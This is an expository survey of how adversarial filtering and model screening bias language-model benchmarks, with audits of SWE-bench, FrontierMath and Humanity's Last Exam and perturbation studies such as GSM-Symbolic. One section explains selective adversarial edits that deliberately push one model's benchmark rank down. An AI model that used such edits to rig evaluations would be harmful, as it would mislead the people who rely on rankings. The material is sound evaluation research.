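| ESIM (older and weaker) | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points | 82.3% |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's lead is largest when BERT is the filter and is four points smaller when RoBERTa is the filter. This is consistent with a modest penalty for the filter model, since RoBERTa still leads on the set filtered with its own embeddings. The researchers also trained the models on the filtered data, so the gaps partly reflect how well each model learned from it.

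### People writing against a live model

In *model-in-the-loop* collection, people write new items while a model answers them, and the model's failures become the test. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and asked for a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The writer saw the model's guess and had up to five tries in the first round, and ten in later rounds, to make it fail. Other people then checked the items the model got wrong. In one example, the passage contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones, and the model accepted the statement that melee weapons are good for both kinds of combat.

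The first round used BERT as the filter, and the next two used versions of RoBERTa. The table shows each model's accuracy on the finished test sets, where guessing would score 33%.

| Round | Filter model | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 33.4% | 20.4% |

The ranking reverses when the filter changes, much as in the toy case. RoBERTa's extra training data in the last two rounds does not explain the reversal, because BERT still led by 3.5 points on round 2 and 6.7 on round 3 when both models trained on the same two standard datasets. Those copies of RoBERTa had not served as filters, so the penalty also applied to models closely related to the filter. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that the writers found weaknesses of a class of models, not of a single trained copy.

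In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three sets of reading questions, changing only the filter model each time, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons. The next table shows how often new copies of BERT and RoBERTa, trained only on ordinary questions from the SQuAD dataset, gave exactly the expected answer.

| Question set | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
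|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no filter | 74.8% | 73.2% | −1.6 points |
| Filter: BiDAF (older and weaker) | 46.4% | 48.9% | 2.5 points |
| Filter: BERT | 24.4% | 31.3% | 6.9 points |
| Filter: RoBERTa | 17.3% | 16.1% | −1.2 points |

Each model does relatively worse on the questions that people wrote to defeat it. But these questions increase difficulty much more than they change the ranking. BERT and RoBERTa each lose more than 40 points on the set written to defeat the other, so most of the questions are hard for both.

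The experiment also shows how much a failure can depend on one training run rather than on a lasting weakness of the model. By design, the filter models got none of their own questions exactly right. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the same models on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, the models got 11% to 20% right. The researchers suggest using several filter models together. Kiela and colleagues did this when they launched Dynabench. They used two models with different architectures for its new round of inference questions, partly to keep the questions from fitting one target too closely.

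### Eighteen filters on four tests

The most thorough study of the problem is *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The study used each of 18 models in turn as the AFLite filter, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. The models' scores on a standard inference test ranged from 60% for a tiny model to 91% for the strongest. The four tests filtered were MNLI and SNLI, which concern inference between sentences, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

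They changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test items. Classifiers trained on the training data predicted the answers to the test items, and AFLite removed every item they predicted reliably. With most filters, the first round alone removed more than half of the test. The models being compared were trained separately on the full training data, so differences in their scores come from the test items, unlike in the SNLI experiment by Le Bras and colleagues.

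Stronger filters produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa. The common-sense tests became harder too, though most models stayed well above chance. A few very weak models instead did slightly better as the filter got stronger. The researchers suggest that weak filters collect items that go against simple rules of thumb, and that weak models rely on those rules.

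The models' ranking changed with the filter, even excluding cases where a model was tested on the set filtered against it. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the instability may be a natural result of difficulty, because a strong filter leaves mostly items on which every model is close to guessing. On the hardest inference sets, the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places.

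The arithmetic supports the second interpretation as a partial explanation. If a filtered set had 1,000 items, chance would typically move each score by about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread evenly over ten points would be only 0.6 points apart. The common-sense tests also fit this interpretation, since their scores stayed further apart and stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones.

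But noise cannot explain the filter model's drop in rank. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the set filtered by the same pretrained model. Nearly all the models fell, typically by several places, and none rose. If noise were the cause, some mid-ranked models would have risen. Either interpretation is a reason for users to be cautious about small differences in rank, but only the bias against the filter model would persist in a larger test.

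Five people had labelled each item in the two inference tests, and strong filters also disproportionately kept items on which they disagreed. These items may be hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment cannot show which.

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on the human-written sets from *Adversarial NLI* and *Beat the AI*. The questions were harder for all the models, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two inference rounds that used it as the filter. They draw only tentative conclusions, because just two of their models had served as filters in those sets.

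### Screening and selective attacks since 2024

BERT and its relatives are obsolete and had to be trained on each task, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current chatbots. But test builders still screen questions against named models. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each submitted question on a panel that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and rejected those the panel could answer. Google DeepMind made the tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard more difficult until two Gemini models scored below 70%. OpenAI used the answers of its own GPT-4 models to screen the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

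Low scores for the screening models are partly a product of the screening, as Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges about its own test. Models that weren't used for screening have an advantage. A company that screens with its own models therefore probably puts them at a disadvantage, though readers might suspect favouritism. To measure the disadvantage, someone would have to screen the same raw questions with a different panel of models and compare the rankings.

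A newer experiment gives some idea of how far a test can tilt against one current type of model. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 285 MMLU questions, leaving the answer options unchanged. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and targeted one of them. In the ordinary search, a program replaced words until the target failed. In the selective search, it kept an edit only if the target failed and the other two models still answered correctly.

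| Questions | Mistral-7B (target) | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Ordinary search | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Selective search | 46% | 74% | 71% |

The ordinary search, aimed only at Mistral-7B, lowered that model's score and lowered the other two models' scores by about half as much. The selective rule eliminated the drop in the other models' scores and was almost as effective against the target. When it targeted Qwen2-7B, that model's score fell from 74% to 47%, below Mistral-7B's 51%, although Qwen2-7B had led by 15 points on the original questions. The rule could also distinguish between models of the same family. In another run, after edits against Qwen2-7B, that model scored 58%, below the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B at 62%.

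These results show that a test builder could change a ranking on purpose, but they probably overstate how selective the edits are. The search rejected edits that made the other models fail, which partly guaranteed that those models' scores would stay steady. A fairer check would use a fourth model that had no part in the search. Several of the paper's other figures come from a small set of chemistry questions and are not comparable with these.

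Some failures may also have little to do with knowledge. The models could produce only one token, and an answer without a valid letter counted as wrong. One edit that Dubrovsky and colleagues describe changed "Answer" at the end of the prompt to "note". A model that responded with something other than a letter would lose the point, even if it knew the answer.

They also trained a model to write paraphrases that would defeat Qwen2.5-7B without access to its internal workings. After two rounds of training, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 81% to 72%, while Mistral-7B lost one point and Llama-3.1-8B lost four. This is close to adaptive generation, since the program scored each paraphrase by how the models answered it and used the scores to write better ones. The smaller effect may be more typical of generators that can only observe answers.

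### Remedies

Using a panel of filter models is the most common suggestion, but its effect depends on how the models' results are combined. In the toy case with independent errors, keeping only the items that both A and B fail leaves 40 of the 1,000. A and B both score 0% on these and an equally good outsider scores 80%, so the panel is as unfair to its members as a single filter would be. Keeping every item that at least one of them fails leaves 360 items. A and B each score 44% and the outsider still scores 80%, so the gap is smaller but remains.

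A panel also reduces the number of items that depend on a quirk of one model or one training run, which is probably its main benefit. However, items with wrong answer keys are especially likely to defeat the whole panel. Phang and colleagues expect that a varied panel would reduce the penalty for any one model but would not solve the problem of contentious labels.

Leaving the filter model out of the comparison is simpler. To compare A and B, a builder can use items that a third model failed. In the toy case, where errors are independent, this gives the correct result of 80% for each model. The tests on RoBERTa's relatives suggest that this works less well if the third model is related to A or B, so it is safer to exclude the filter's close relatives too. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model's score to measure a test's difficulty.

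Another option is to filter with an older or weaker model. The test filtered with BiDAF was still far harder than ordinary SQuAD questions for BERT and RoBERTa, neither of which had been the target. On SNLI, filtering with the weak ESIM model lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by nearly 14 points without changing the order of the two stronger models. A weak filter makes the test fairer, but it may leave in items that current models solve easily.

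The easiest safeguard is to publish results on the unfiltered items as well. If the builder in the toy case also reports scores on all 1,000 items, readers will see that A and B are equal. Adaptive generators usually produce some items that the target model answers correctly, and developers could keep and report those too, although the pool would still be skewed toward that model's weak topics.

Developers can also use the unfiltered results to report *transfer*, the extent to which items written to defeat one model also defeat others. If B's error rate is 20% on the unfiltered items and 60% on the filtered ones, most of the items the search found are hard for both models. If B's error rate is still 20% on the filtered items, the failures seem specific to A. Developers should report transfer separately for each task, since Brown and colleagues found that it varied between law and forecasting.

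Knowing which model a search targeted can also rule out this bias as the cause of another model's low score. AutoBencher found its Fordism questions by searching against Mistral-7B, so a bias against the target cannot explain why Gemini Pro scored even lower on them.

### When the bias does no harm

A developer who wants to repair one model doesn't need a fair comparison with others. A test set on which the model scores 0% is useful because it contains only failures. Other models can still help check the items. If several unrelated models give the same "wrong" answer, the developer should check the answer key before changing the model. If they answer correctly, the item is probably sound and the target model has something to learn from it.

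The bias returns when the same items are used to compare the model with its successor. If B in the toy case were the next version of A, the model would appear to have improved from 0% to 80% on the filtered set, even though its accuracy on all 1,000 items had not changed.

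## Item audits: invalid, ambiguous and mislabelled questions

Someone has to check the item itself to know whether it is sound. Comparing filter models doesn't show this, because when the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### How a search concentrates bad items

In the earlier example, a generator writes 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys. Those 50 make up about a third of the failures of a target that gets 90% of the sound items right. A stronger target that gets 98% right fails only 19 sound items, so the bad items make up 72% of its failures.

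In general, if e is the share of bad items and a is the target's accuracy on sound ones, the share of failures that come from bad items is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

| Share of items that are bad | Target's accuracy 60% | Target's accuracy 90% | Target's accuracy 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 12% | 34% | 72% |
| 10% | 22% | 53% | 85% |

When a target model scores 98%, bad items will stay below a tenth of its failures only if the generator gets no more than about two answer keys in 1,000 wrong. People found an error rate of 5% in AutoBencher's items, which would be far too high for such a target.

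Retesting increases the share of failures that come from bad items. If half of the 90% target's 95 failures on sound items were slips that disappeared on a second try, bad items would rise from a third of all failures to about half of those that remain.

When a target's accuracy on sound items is unknown, dividing the share of wrong answer keys by the target's failure rate gives an upper limit on the share of its failures that wrong keys could explain. Annotators judged 6.4% of the answer keys in *ProbeLLM* wrong, and its targets failed between 31% and 90% of the questions. If the annotators' sample was typical, wrong keys could account for up to about a fifth of the strongest targets' failures and up to about 7% of the weakest targets' failures.

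These figures assume that a bad item always counts as a failure. That is roughly true of wrong keys, but a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key or guesses what a badly specified test requires.

### Five kinds of defect

The first four examples in the table are invented. The fifth comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects.

| Defect | Example |
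|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key says the Emperor negotiated with Sweden in Münster, but those talks took place in Osnabrück. |
| Several defensible answers | A question asks which territory Sweden gained in 1648. The key accepts only Western Pomerania, although Sweden also gained Wismar, Bremen and Verden. |
| Missing information | A question asks how many kreuzer a thaler was worth but gives no year, although the rate rose several-fold during the coinage crisis. |
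| Unsolvable problem | A question asks for two consecutive even numbers that add up to 36. The nearest sums are 34 and 38. |
| Faulty scoring code | The tests look for a function with a particular name that the task never mentions. |

In the last example, a model has to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. A working fix that gives the function another name fails with an import error.

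Audits often use finer categories. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts defects into 19 types, of which five concern the question, four the final answer and ten the reference solution. Faults in the reference solution may not affect scores, since scoring is usually based only on the final answer. This makes it risky to compare error rates from different audits.

Some defects instead let wrong answers pass. A search that keeps only failures will discard those items and may therefore miss a real weakness.

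### Audits of coding tests

The clearest case of concentration comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit published in February 2026. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged.

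The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, as with `get_annotation`. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One of those tasks came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fix the described bug and still fail.

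The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%. That is still high for a benchmark built to remove these flaws. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500.

If no model could solve the 82 flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. Flawed problems may therefore account for much of the gap between that score and 100%. But models did solve some of these problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from release notes. Passing a flawed problem can therefore be a sign that the model saw the answer in training.

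OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined those:

- AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
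- Five software engineers reviewed each task and formed an opinion before they could consult the filter's analysis. This review counted 249 (34.1%).

Nobody reports a similar review of the 445 unflagged tasks, so the total could be higher. An outside audit of both benchmarks would be more convincing, because OpenAI's models compete on them.

The Pro results show that models can pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed about 144. Even if all of those failures were among the 200 broken tasks, the model would still have passed about 56 broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from tests that are too lenient, which the agent review found to be the main problem in about 30 tasks. The rest must have another explanation, such as a good guess at what the tests required or prior exposure to the code. For coding tests, the formula above therefore overstates the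 share of failures that bad items cause.

### Audits of expert questions

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced in June that a new version addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Changes were no more common in Tier 4, the hardest group, where they affected 19 of 50 problems.

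Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and notes that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors affected every model about equally. Bad items can distort claims about what models cannot do much more than they distort rankings. If a right answer to a faulty problem always counted as wrong, no model could have scored above 58% on the old version through correct answers alone. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the fourth.

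*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) resembles the result of an adaptive search, since a panel of leading models had failed all 2,500 of its questions. Subject experts wrote the questions, and those that the models failed went through two rounds of human review. The public could also report errors after release.

Suppose 5% of the submitted questions were defective and the models could solve 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and about 50 defective ones would survive, so about 21% of the survivors would be defective before human review. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the first outside audit, which found a problem of at least this size. The research organisation FutureHouse checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images, using independent experts and a program that searches the scientific literature.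 Published papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

A contradicting paper doesn't prove that the key is wrong, since papers in biology often disagree. Scale AI, one of the two organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, did its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. The original review was unlikely to catch such errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

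The largest audit, by Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, covers the whole exam. Outside experts judged the questions, several strong models attempted them eight times each, and internal experts used both sets of results to make the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the others that seemed fixable, and the repairs could not change what a question tests. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The experts could not settle the remaining 689.

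Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but the other 73% did not necessarily all have wrong answers. The change in scores gives a better idea of the extent of the errors. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the questions with a faulty statement or answer. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the exam, which is in line with the other two audits.

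The gain could also be partly circular. Models helped identify suspect questions and suggested some of the repairs. Where a repair adopted the answer that most models gave, those models' scores would rise whether or not the answer was right. Human experts made the final decisions, but a fairer test would use models that played no part in the revision.

A wrong answer key can also make a model look overconfident. Phan and colleagues observed that models gave wrong answers to the exam with high confidence, and took this as evidence that the models judge their own uncertainty poorly. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or key, so some of the confident answers marked wrong were probably right.

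### What this means for generated tests

Humans, mostly experts, wrote all four of these tests. Their error rates don't carry over directly to items that a model writes, but they are a reason not to assume that a generated item is valid if it looks as good as a human-written one. Serious defects remained after work by paid experts, several rounds of review and, for SWE-bench Verified, a campaign to remove them.

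Generated items may have fewer defects when the questions are simple. Checking a date against an encyclopedia article takes a minute, but checking a research-level proof takes hours. The error rates of 5% for AutoBencher and 6.4% for *ProbeLLM* come mostly from easier questions. As target models improve, generators will have to write harder questions, and their error rates will probably rise towards those of the expert-written tests.

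Generated tests also have fewer readers. Thousands of people used Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, and their complaints led to some of the audits. Only one person may ever read the questions that a search generates for a single model. But audits are taking less human work, since strong models can now do much of the first pass, and developers can build the same kind of check into the generator.

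### Computed answers and source documents

Computing the answer key with a program nearly eliminates calculation errors, but the code may solve a slightly different problem from the one the question describes, as when a template added teaspoons to cups. More computation will not reveal this mismatch, because the program does not process the question's wording.

A source document protects against invented facts, but it can be outdated or disagree with other sources. In the specialist subjects covered by the FutureHouse audit, the literature contradicted or complicated about half of the official answers. A document also doesn't show that its answer is the only correct one. For example, an article on the peace of 1648 that mentions only Pomerania would support the faulty key in the table.

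Using both methods, as *ProbeLLM* does, covers more kinds of question, but the same model still chooses the search queries, the pages to rely on and the calculations to run.

### Agreement between strong models

If there is no program or document to check the answer against, the generator can have several strong models solve each item and keep the items on which they agree. Fu and colleagues did this for their mathematics problems with DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5.

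Requiring models to agree on an answer removes many bad items, but it also removes hard ones. Suppose three models make independent errors. If each solves 80% of a group of problems, all three will be right on 51% of them, but if each solves 40% of a harder group, all three will be right on only 6%. The filter discards most of the hard problems the search was meant to find, including any that all three models get wrong in different ways.

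The filter also keeps errors that the models share. Suppose that on five of every 100 problems all three models give the same wrong answer because of a shared misconception, and that each solves 80% of the rest, with independent errors. The filter keeps about 49 problems with correct keys and all five with wrong ones, so 9% of the surviving keys are wrong. A target model without the misconception would be marked wrong on those five items. Models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions, and a human reviewer catches them only if they solve the problem independently.

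For the same reason, this method suits targets weaker than the models that set the answer keys. It can't find a weakness that the target shares with all of those models.

Fu and colleagues used the target model to write the problems and found that it wrote more flawed ones when guided by the most accurate hypotheses about its weaknesses. The items most likely to expose those weaknesses were therefore also the most likely to be defective, so the quality of the final set depended heavily on the filter.

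### Validity gates and model judges

A *validity gate* is an automatic check that an item must pass before entering the test. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) applied a series of these gates to rewritten school mathematics problems. The rewrites included paraphrases, added sentences and conflicting instructions. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed (about 79%).

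The gates complement each other. In an invented example, the problem is to find how many apples Tom has if he starts with 5 and buys 3 more.

1. The first gate checks that the numbers are still there. It would reject a paraphrase that turned 5 into 6 but accept one in which Tom sells 3 apples.
2. The second gate asks a language model whether the new text implies the original. It would reject the version in which Tom sells apples. It might accept one that adds "his sister then eats one", because Tom still had 5 apples and bought 3.
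3. The third gate asks a model whether any added text is irrelevant to the answer. It should reject the sister.

Some kinds of rewrite do not go through all three checks. For conflicting instructions, one model's judgement is the only check on meaning. For questions deliberately made unanswerable, another model confirms that no answer exists.

The pass rate does not show how many bad items remain. If the gates caught four out of five bad candidates and rejected nothing else, 1,200 rejections would mean there were 1,500 bad candidates, 300 of which entered the test, about 7% of the total. Only a human check of the admitted items could measure how many remain. Golsefid recommends one because the model judges may have their own biases.

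*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how far to trust a single judge. Its system writes English questions for American schools. The generator drafts an item and rereads it as a hostile reviewer, then a separate commercial model judges the result. That judge passed 97.8% of 9,074 items. The researchers then gave a sample to three models from other companies without showing them the first verdict. The table shows how many items each judge accepted out of 100 of each type.

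| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own judge | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97% | 87% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 99% |

The judges mostly agree about multiple-choice questions, where the generator writes all the options, but disagree about fill-in-the-blank questions, where the key has to list every acceptable word. GPT-5.1 rejected 13 of the blanks that the system's own judge had passed, 12 of them mainly because the key was incomplete. Gemini rejected 31, 18 of them for the same reason. An adaptive search would record a false failure whenever the target model chose an acceptable word that the key left out.

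Across all the items, the first judge agreed only weakly with the others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.13 after an adjustment for how rarely the first judge rejected an item. Yet that judge changed its verdict on only 3% to 7% of the items it saw again. Repeating the same judge therefore makes a pass rate look reliable without making it more accurate. The outside judges are models too, and some of Gemini's rejections may be mistakes.

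Adding instructions didn't fix the answer keys for fill-in-the-blank questions. When the developers added rules against listing too many answers, the number of keys with too many fell from eight to three in one small audit, but the number of incomplete keys rose from two to four. A judge that decides whether each answer fits the context would probably work better than a complete list, though it would also make errors.

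### Human review

People can catch defects that none of the automatic checks cover, but the quality of their review depends on their time and knowledge. A few minutes per question was too little for Humanity's Last Exam, and even with a much more careful procedure, experts left 28% of its questions unsettled. Reviewers can also defer to the answer key if they see it before working out the answer themselves. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro saw the reference solution from the start, which may have made some of them too quick to accept its approach, although they found more broken tasks than the agents did.

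A developer who can check only some items should start with a random sample of the target's failures, because bad items are concentrated there. If 30 randomly chosen failures are all sound, the share of bad items among the failures is probably below 10%. But a sample of failures misses items that wrongly passed the target. In 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, accepting wrong answers was the problem the engineers named most often, so the sample should also include some of the target's successes.

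## Perturbation experiments: reasoning limits or artifacts of the test

A test item with a correct answer key can still mislead, because a model may fail it for reasons unrelated to the skill it is meant to test. One way to look for such reasons is to make a change that should not matter, called a *perturbation*, and see whether the model still succeeds.

Suppose an item reads "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 26. An experimenter can replace the baker with a cook, change the numbers, reword the question or add an irrelevant detail, such as that five of the trays are new. Each variant is paired with its original for comparison. A drop in accuracy on the variants has at least five possible explanations.

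| Explanation | What the results should look like |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the published item | It does best on the published version and about equally well on all new versions |
| Its reasoning is brittle | It fails some versions that people find no harder than the others |
| The change made the item harder or unclear | People do worse too, and unrelated models give the same "wrong" answer |
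| The answer is too long to write out | Answers break off, and the model succeeds if it may answer in a shorter form |
| Chance | About as many items go from wrong to right as from right to wrong |

### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. Annotators marked the names and numbers that could vary and added conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answer a whole number. A program then drew 50 variants of each template, giving 50 versions of the 100-question test. The researchers read ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

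Some sets changed only names and numbers, while others added clauses to the problem. In a question about the price of a phone call, for example, the added clauses introduce a cheaper rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. Another set, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that does not affect the answer. In one of its questions, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small ones.

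The table shows accuracy for six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
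| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. The headline drop of "up to 65%" appears to be the percentage-point difference between Phi-3-mini's 83.7% on the full GSM8K test and its 18.0% on problems with an irrelevant clause added.

The results on longer questions provide little evidence for or against this hypothesis. An extra rate or discount requires more calculations, so accuracy should fall for the same reason it falls on DyVal's deeper trees. The researchers also doubted that more training would help, because a small model trained on 10,000 questions with one extra clause improved slightly on such questions and got worse on questions with two extra clauses. But o1-preview already scored between 92.7% and 95.4% at every length.

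### New names and numbers: a small drop

Accuracy was lower on the variants for 22 of the 25 models, usually by a few points. This count is weaker evidence than it appears because all the models took the same 100 original questions. Five pairs of models also have identical results on the variants, including the spread between sets. This suggests a copying error, so there may be only 20 separate results.

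Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether a drop was real by comparing the average of the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. By this test, Gemma2-9B's drop of 7.9 points is about 19 standard errors. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected that the experiment compares two datasets, so the test should include the uncertainty in both. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the same drop is only around two standard errors, and most models dropped by less. In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

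The researchers still reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a school problem will solve it every time, whatever the names, so answers should not be treated as weighted coin flips. Gemma2-9B did fail renamed versions of questions it had solved in their original form. This is a fair point about reliability, but it depends on how consistently people solve such problems. The researchers believe that human variation is extremely small, but they did not measure it.

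The spread between the 50 sets is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found notable because only names and numbers had changed. If the model had an independent 79.1% chance of getting each question right, the gap would typically be about 18 points. The real gap is probably smaller because the model nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others.

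Larger numbers explain part of the drop. The variants have more three-digit answers than the originals, and Gemma2-9B got 98.3% of its written calculations right on the variants, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. If a problem takes four calculations, the extra arithmetic errors would account for about two points of the 7.9-point drop. Memorisation of the original problems could explain some of the rest, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest.

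### The irrelevant clause: a large drop with an unclear cause

Chance can't explain the drop on GSM-NoOp, where even o1-preview scored 15 points lower than on the ordinary variants. It is still unclear whether a careful reader would consider the added clauses irrelevant.

Some of the added details were not obviously irrelevant. One question lists the current prices of school supplies and asks how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The expected answer ignores the inflation clause, but "assuming" normally introduces something to use. o1-preview took 10% off and was marked wrong. Another question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison. People tend to expect every detail in a school problem to matter, so some would probably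 make the same mistakes.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved questions that each contained an irrelevant clause, which should have made it clear that such clauses can be ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Showing eight solved variants of the test question without the clause did not restore most models' accuracy either, though some of the weaker models improved a lot.

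In an August 2026 study by Golsefid, two later models did not show the steep drop seen in 2024. Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 original questions and used automatic checks to verify that the additions didn't affect the answers. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98.0% on the unchanged questions and 96.6% with the additions, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94.3% to 94.7%.

Newer models may be better at ignoring distractions, but the sentences may also have been easier to ignore. The same model, GPT-4o mini, fell from 95.0% to 54.1% on GSM-NoOp but only from 89.3% to 68.3% on Golsefid's questions. The prompts and scoring also differed, but this suggests that a good part of the original drop came from the particular clauses in GSM-NoOp.

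### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 an Apple team that included four of the GSM-Symbolic researchers used puzzles of increasing size to test *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. The method resembles DyVal's in that one number sets the complexity. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi*: move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
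- *Checker Jumping*: swap two rows of n checkers by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing*: ferry n actors and their n agents across a river. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there.
- *Blocks World*: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

The model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The model had about 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens of output.

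On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to about zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also wrote shorter reasoning. Giving a model the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

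### Replies about output length

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argued that the models had hit limits on answer length. In one replication, a model cut off its list of moves with a note that this was to keep the answer short.

The first version of the reply overestimated the length of a solution because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. The corrected version allows about ten tokens per move, so a model with 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, but most models had failed before nine. Lawsen then suggested that models choose to stop early, which is possible but much harder to show than a token limit.

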